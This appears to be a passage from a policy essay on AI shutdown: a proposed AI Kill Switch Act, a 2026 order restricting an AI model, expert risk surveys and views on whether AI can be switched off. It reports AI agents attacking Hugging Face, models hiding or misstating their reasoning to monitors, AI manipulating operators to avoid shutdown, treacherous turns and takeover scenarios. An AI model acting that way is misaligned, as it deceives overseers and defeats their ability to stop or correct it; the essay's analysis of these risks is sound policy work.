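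The AI Kill Switch Act meets part of this demand. It lists the grounds for an order, requires the secretary to report each one to Congress, and lets the company go to court. But no outside expert would have to confirm that an incident had happened, and the order would stay in force while the company asked the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. The Fable dispute ended in 18 days without a ruling, so a company with a good case might win in court only after most of the damage was done. An order that expired after a week or two unless a judge extended it would be harder to abuse and could be issued just as quickly in an emergency.

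### Services that depend on the model

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm "existential", which may be the kind of exaggeration common in lawsuits, but it had no warning and had done nothing wrong. The order also cut off people who were using the models to find and fix security weaknesses. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

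A shutdown mechanism is a target, like a drone's abort channel. An enemy who gained control of it could stop every service that depended on the model, and the damage from such an attack will grow as more hospitals, banks and utilities rely on a few models. The headline of a 2026 opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, overstates this danger.

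The bill tries to limit the harm. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service to a backup or an earlier version. The June case suggests that using an earlier version can work for ordinary office tasks, since Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. It would not help if the earlier version had the same fault, or if a hospital had tested its systems only with the newest model.

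Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers the economic objection by comparing kill switches to car brakes. Beall argues that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know somebody can stop it. That may be true of a switch the customer or developer controls, but one that a government can use without notice might reduce their trust. Duncan reports that the June order shook trust abroad in the reliability of American AI.

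### Models beyond the order's reach

An American shutdown order has little effect on a model that someone in another country has downloaded. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think American export controls can't keep frontier AI from spreading, though they believe the United States could regulate AI better at home. Anthropic's tests support the first claim. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities that had led the government to restrict Fable 5, so anyone who wanted to find them could have switched models.

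The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't exempt foreign companies, and it would let the department investigate abroad where the law allows. Collecting a fine from a company with no American business would be harder. The bill might not cover developers who give their model weights away, because it applies to companies that offer a system as a service and earn a lot of money from it. An American company that earned enough by hosting an open model would still have to be able to shut down the copies it runs.

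This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown law alone, but a weaker one against having such a law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an American company's computers, and an American official could have told that company to stop them. A law that applied only to American companies would still cover many of the most capable models.

### A company's reluctance to stop its own product

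A developer may keep a model available because it believes the model is safe, as well as for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic then obeyed a legal order within hours. It may well have been right to refuse the request, given how minor the flaw appears to have been. But a company that was wrong about its model could also refuse, and a government that could only make requests could not stop it.

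Fines should help, though they would deter larger companies less. A company that takes in $500 million a year from its model earns about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would cost it about two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. A company that takes in $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. For a company that size, the provision that lets the attorney general ask a federal court to intervene matters more, because executives who defy a court order can go to prison.

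## The coming decades: How optimistic experts are, and what could change

A fine or a court order works only while the company can still stop its system. Experts disagree about how long companies will be able to do so, and about whether anyone would use a working off switch.

### What the surveys measured

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Each time, it asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

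| Year | People who took part | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports the 2016 result, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports the 2022 result, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest. The median did not change, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and their views may differ from those of the researchers who did.

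In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked 661 of the researchers how likely it was that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Another 1,321 answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, with a median of 5%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number, and the wording evidently affected the answers a great deal.

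None of these figures measures the chance that an off switch would work. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous system will resist its operators, and a 10% chance that they then fail to stop it. If failure means catastrophe, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A colleague who puts the chance of resistance at 10% and the chance of the switch then failing at 50% would also answer 5% on the survey, despite thinking the switch is five times as likely to fail.

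*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that asked more directly about switching AI off. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Only 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29.

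There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came through a single fellowship programme. The word "always" is also a problem, because someone who expects an off switch to work 95% of the time ought to disagree with the statement. Field therefore measured belief in a perfect switch. None of these surveys asked for the probability that operators could stop a system that resisted.

Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed with the statement about switching AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. The gap may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about supervising it. Field also gave each participant a short text, and although several of the texts argued that AI was dangerous,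 participants' opinions hardly changed.

The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the broader question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Well-known individuals differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). There is no standard method for calculating such a number, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, so the reasons behind these estimates are more useful than the percentages.

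### Ordinary engineering and institutions

LeCun has long held that people will keep control of AI as they do of other technology. In the 2019 exchange with Russell, he expected engineers to build in safeguards and add more when something went wrong. OpenAI did roughly that after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A failure that engineers could not correct would be the strongest evidence against this view.

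In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on institutions. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI might design a drug in days, but the clinical trials would still take years. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as a separate species.

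Kapoor and colleagues are optimistic without relying on a universal off switch. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a society that can withstand some AI systems behaving badly. Evidence that AI can do open-ended research on AI might change their minds, since that would remove people as a bottleneck in its development. They plan to test for this ability regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

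Slow adoption protects well against a hospital handing its wards to AI too soon. It protects much less against agents that break in, because they can attack organizations that haven't adopted them, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Other sceptics think the whole discussion is confused. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of superintelligent entities escaping human oversight distorts understanding and misdirects public concern. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated public debate at least once a year since 2023. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when disaster will come, but the break-ins of summer 2026 were real, however people describe them.

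### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people can keep control if AI companies give safety research time to catch up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

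That essay, published on 30 November, proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the proposed wait would gain much less time than that. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The exact numbers depend on the forecasting model, but the reason the delay is so short is convincing. During the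 wait, researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work will be enough for much more capable ones.

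Amodei also has a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's promise to stop would be worth more if someone outside Anthropic could judge when the condition had been met. The outside evaluators he wants in every frontier company might help if they can publish what they find.

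### Talking people out of it

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that people would use an off switch. When CBS asked him in October 2023 why people couldn't simply turn off a malevolent system, he replied that such systems would be able to manipulate people, having learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

This argument is harder to answer than the one about a machine that guards its power supply, because it holds even if the switch works perfectly. A system that could not touch the switch might still convince the person controlling it that the alarm was false, or that thousands of patients would die if the system stopped, and some of those claims might be true.

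But a system can only persuade people it communicates with. Operators can decide in advance what will count as a reason to stop, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. They can also give the decision to somebody who never talks to the system. These precautions should work fairly well against a last-minute plea. They would do less against a system that had given excellent advice for years and gradually convinced everyone that the precautions were a waste of money.

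At a conference in August 2025, Hinton said developers should try to protect people by giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. Evidence that training could reliably do this would presumably make him more hopeful. Anthropic's experiments with teaching models the reasons for good behaviour are a modest start.

### A superintelligence nobody could stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think no off switch would work on a superintelligence, so their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a halt before a superintelligence is built. They expect that training would produce goals nobody chose, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue those goals with resources people need to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's best-known summary, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you're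 made of atoms that it can use for something else".

Good behaviour in tests does little to reassure some experts, because an AI system might make what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, behaving well while it is weak and turning against its developers once it is powerful enough to ignore them. Their argument suggests that they could be reassured only if developers understood AI systems much better, well enough to predict what a system would do once it had that power.

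The argument is strongest if superintelligence arrives suddenly. If it arrives gradually, people may learn from the failures of weaker systems, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems that cannot defeat people may not apply to the first system that can. Nobody can test that reply safely, which is partly why the disagreement persists.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. That is a fair criticism of some people, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite hold that belief. They think disaster would follow *if* someone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they are campaigning to stop anyone from doing so.

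### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people building these systems have become more pessimistic. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

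One researcher made almost the same point as Hinton, telling Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

This is important testimony, but it is not a survey. The sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a small fraction of either company, and the article doesn't describe the tests in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face showed this, because the agents behind it ran mostly on an unreleased model.

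### When stopping costs too much

People may also leave a dangerous system running because they can't manage without it. Suppose operators suspect an AI system is about to cause $200 billion of damage, which switching it off would prevent. If the shutdown would cost $2 billion, it is worth ordering once they think there is more than a 1% chance they are right. If hospitals, banks and factories have come to rely on the system and the shutdown would cost $100 billion, the operators need to be more than 50% sure.

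Dependence therefore helps the manipulative AI Hinton describes. It would only have to keep dependent operators undecided, whereas it would have to remove nearly all doubt about its intentions if they didn't depend on it. Backups have the opposite effect, because an organisation with a plan for a shutdown, which McEachran says every organisation now needs, can act on weaker evidence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

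If AI does most of the work, workers will no longer receive most of the income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human decisions will lose business to companies that don't, which can then spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and later be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems could put both to more profitable use.

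Every AI system in this scenario could have a working off switch. The operators would not use it because doing so would ruin them, and the people who wanted it used would have no way to force them.

The most detailed criticism, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but asks why human ownership would disappear too. If AI systems own nothing, their earnings go to the people who own them, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. The likely result is a small group of extremely powerful people, who could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control too. The critic thinks the AI systems would probably also have to be misaligned for everyone to lose power, and guesses that universal disempowerment by *well-aligned* AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

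This seems right about who would end up in control. If the critic is correct, somebody could still switch the machines off, but most people would have no say in whether that happened, so the difference might be small for them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People organise against technologies they fear, and their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but Jedlička expects serious social conflict instead, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. A society in conflict may struggle to agree on when to switch an AI system off.

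### From now to 2030

For the rest of this decade, the outcome will probably depend mostly on how capable AI systems become and how far copies of them spread. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as Sinha reports.

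AI systems still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so one that crippled human society would soon fail too. Michael Vermeer of RAND made a similar point to Hall, noting that many tasks require a physical presence. This dependence makes a lasting takeover much harder, but it would not prevent a disaster, since a system might act without accounting for it.

Locks built into chips will come too late to help much. By CNAS's 2024 estimate, companies that began developing secure versions in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Every chip already sold would still lack the lock.

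Society can also still do without any particular model, as customers did for 18 days in June 2026. The weak point is noticing that something is wrong. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained in September 2026 that agents were already "running loose in our networks", according to McEachran. His bill would have a federal agency write standards for controlling them.

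### The 2030s

Chip locks could matter a lot in the 2030s if governments require them early. If every chip sold after 2030 had one and the number of chips in the world doubled each year, the share without locks would fall to half after one year and to about 3% after five. That would make it very difficult to train a new frontier model in secret.

It would not be enough to stop every escaped copy. If there were 100 million chips by then, 3% would be about 3 million, which could in theory host more than 300,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at eight chips per copy. Governments would have to track down or retire those chips as well.

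Robots are the other major uncertainty. In 2023 the researchers estimated a 50% chance that a machine would be able to wire a new house by about 2040. That task is a reasonable proxy for the skills needed to keep a data centre running. If they were right, AI systems would depend on people for physical maintenance for most of the decade.

The experts may have been too cautious. The same survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but an AI model proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in three. Physical work has often been harder to automate than people expected, so robots may not advance faster than forecast, but the 2040 date is not guaranteed.

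In the coming decades, dependence on AI may matter more than whether it can technically be switched off. A country that had closed its older systems and dismissed the people who knew how to run them could find a shutdown too damaging to carry out, even if every chip had a built-in lock to disable it.

### The 2040s and beyond

Forecasts this far ahead are little more than guesses. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so a change of wording moved the answer by nearly 70 years.

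The same researchers were asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median researcher gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

*The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* is far gloomier. It concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, on the grounds that systems capable of doing so are possible, that someone will build them, that some will be misaligned, and that many of those would benefit from disempowering people. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion needs all four. A reader who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is still alarming but far from certain.

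Whether people could still switch AI off in the 2040s would depend above all on two of the conditions. If robots could mine materials, make chips and repair power lines, AI systems would no longer need human help to keep running, and people might have to fight for control of the power station to cut the power. If people could no longer produce food, treat patients or run an electricity grid without AI, they might not dare to switch it off.

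The second condition is easier for people to influence, and they can measure it long before the 2040s. An electricity company could run part of its network without AI for a day each year and see what failed.
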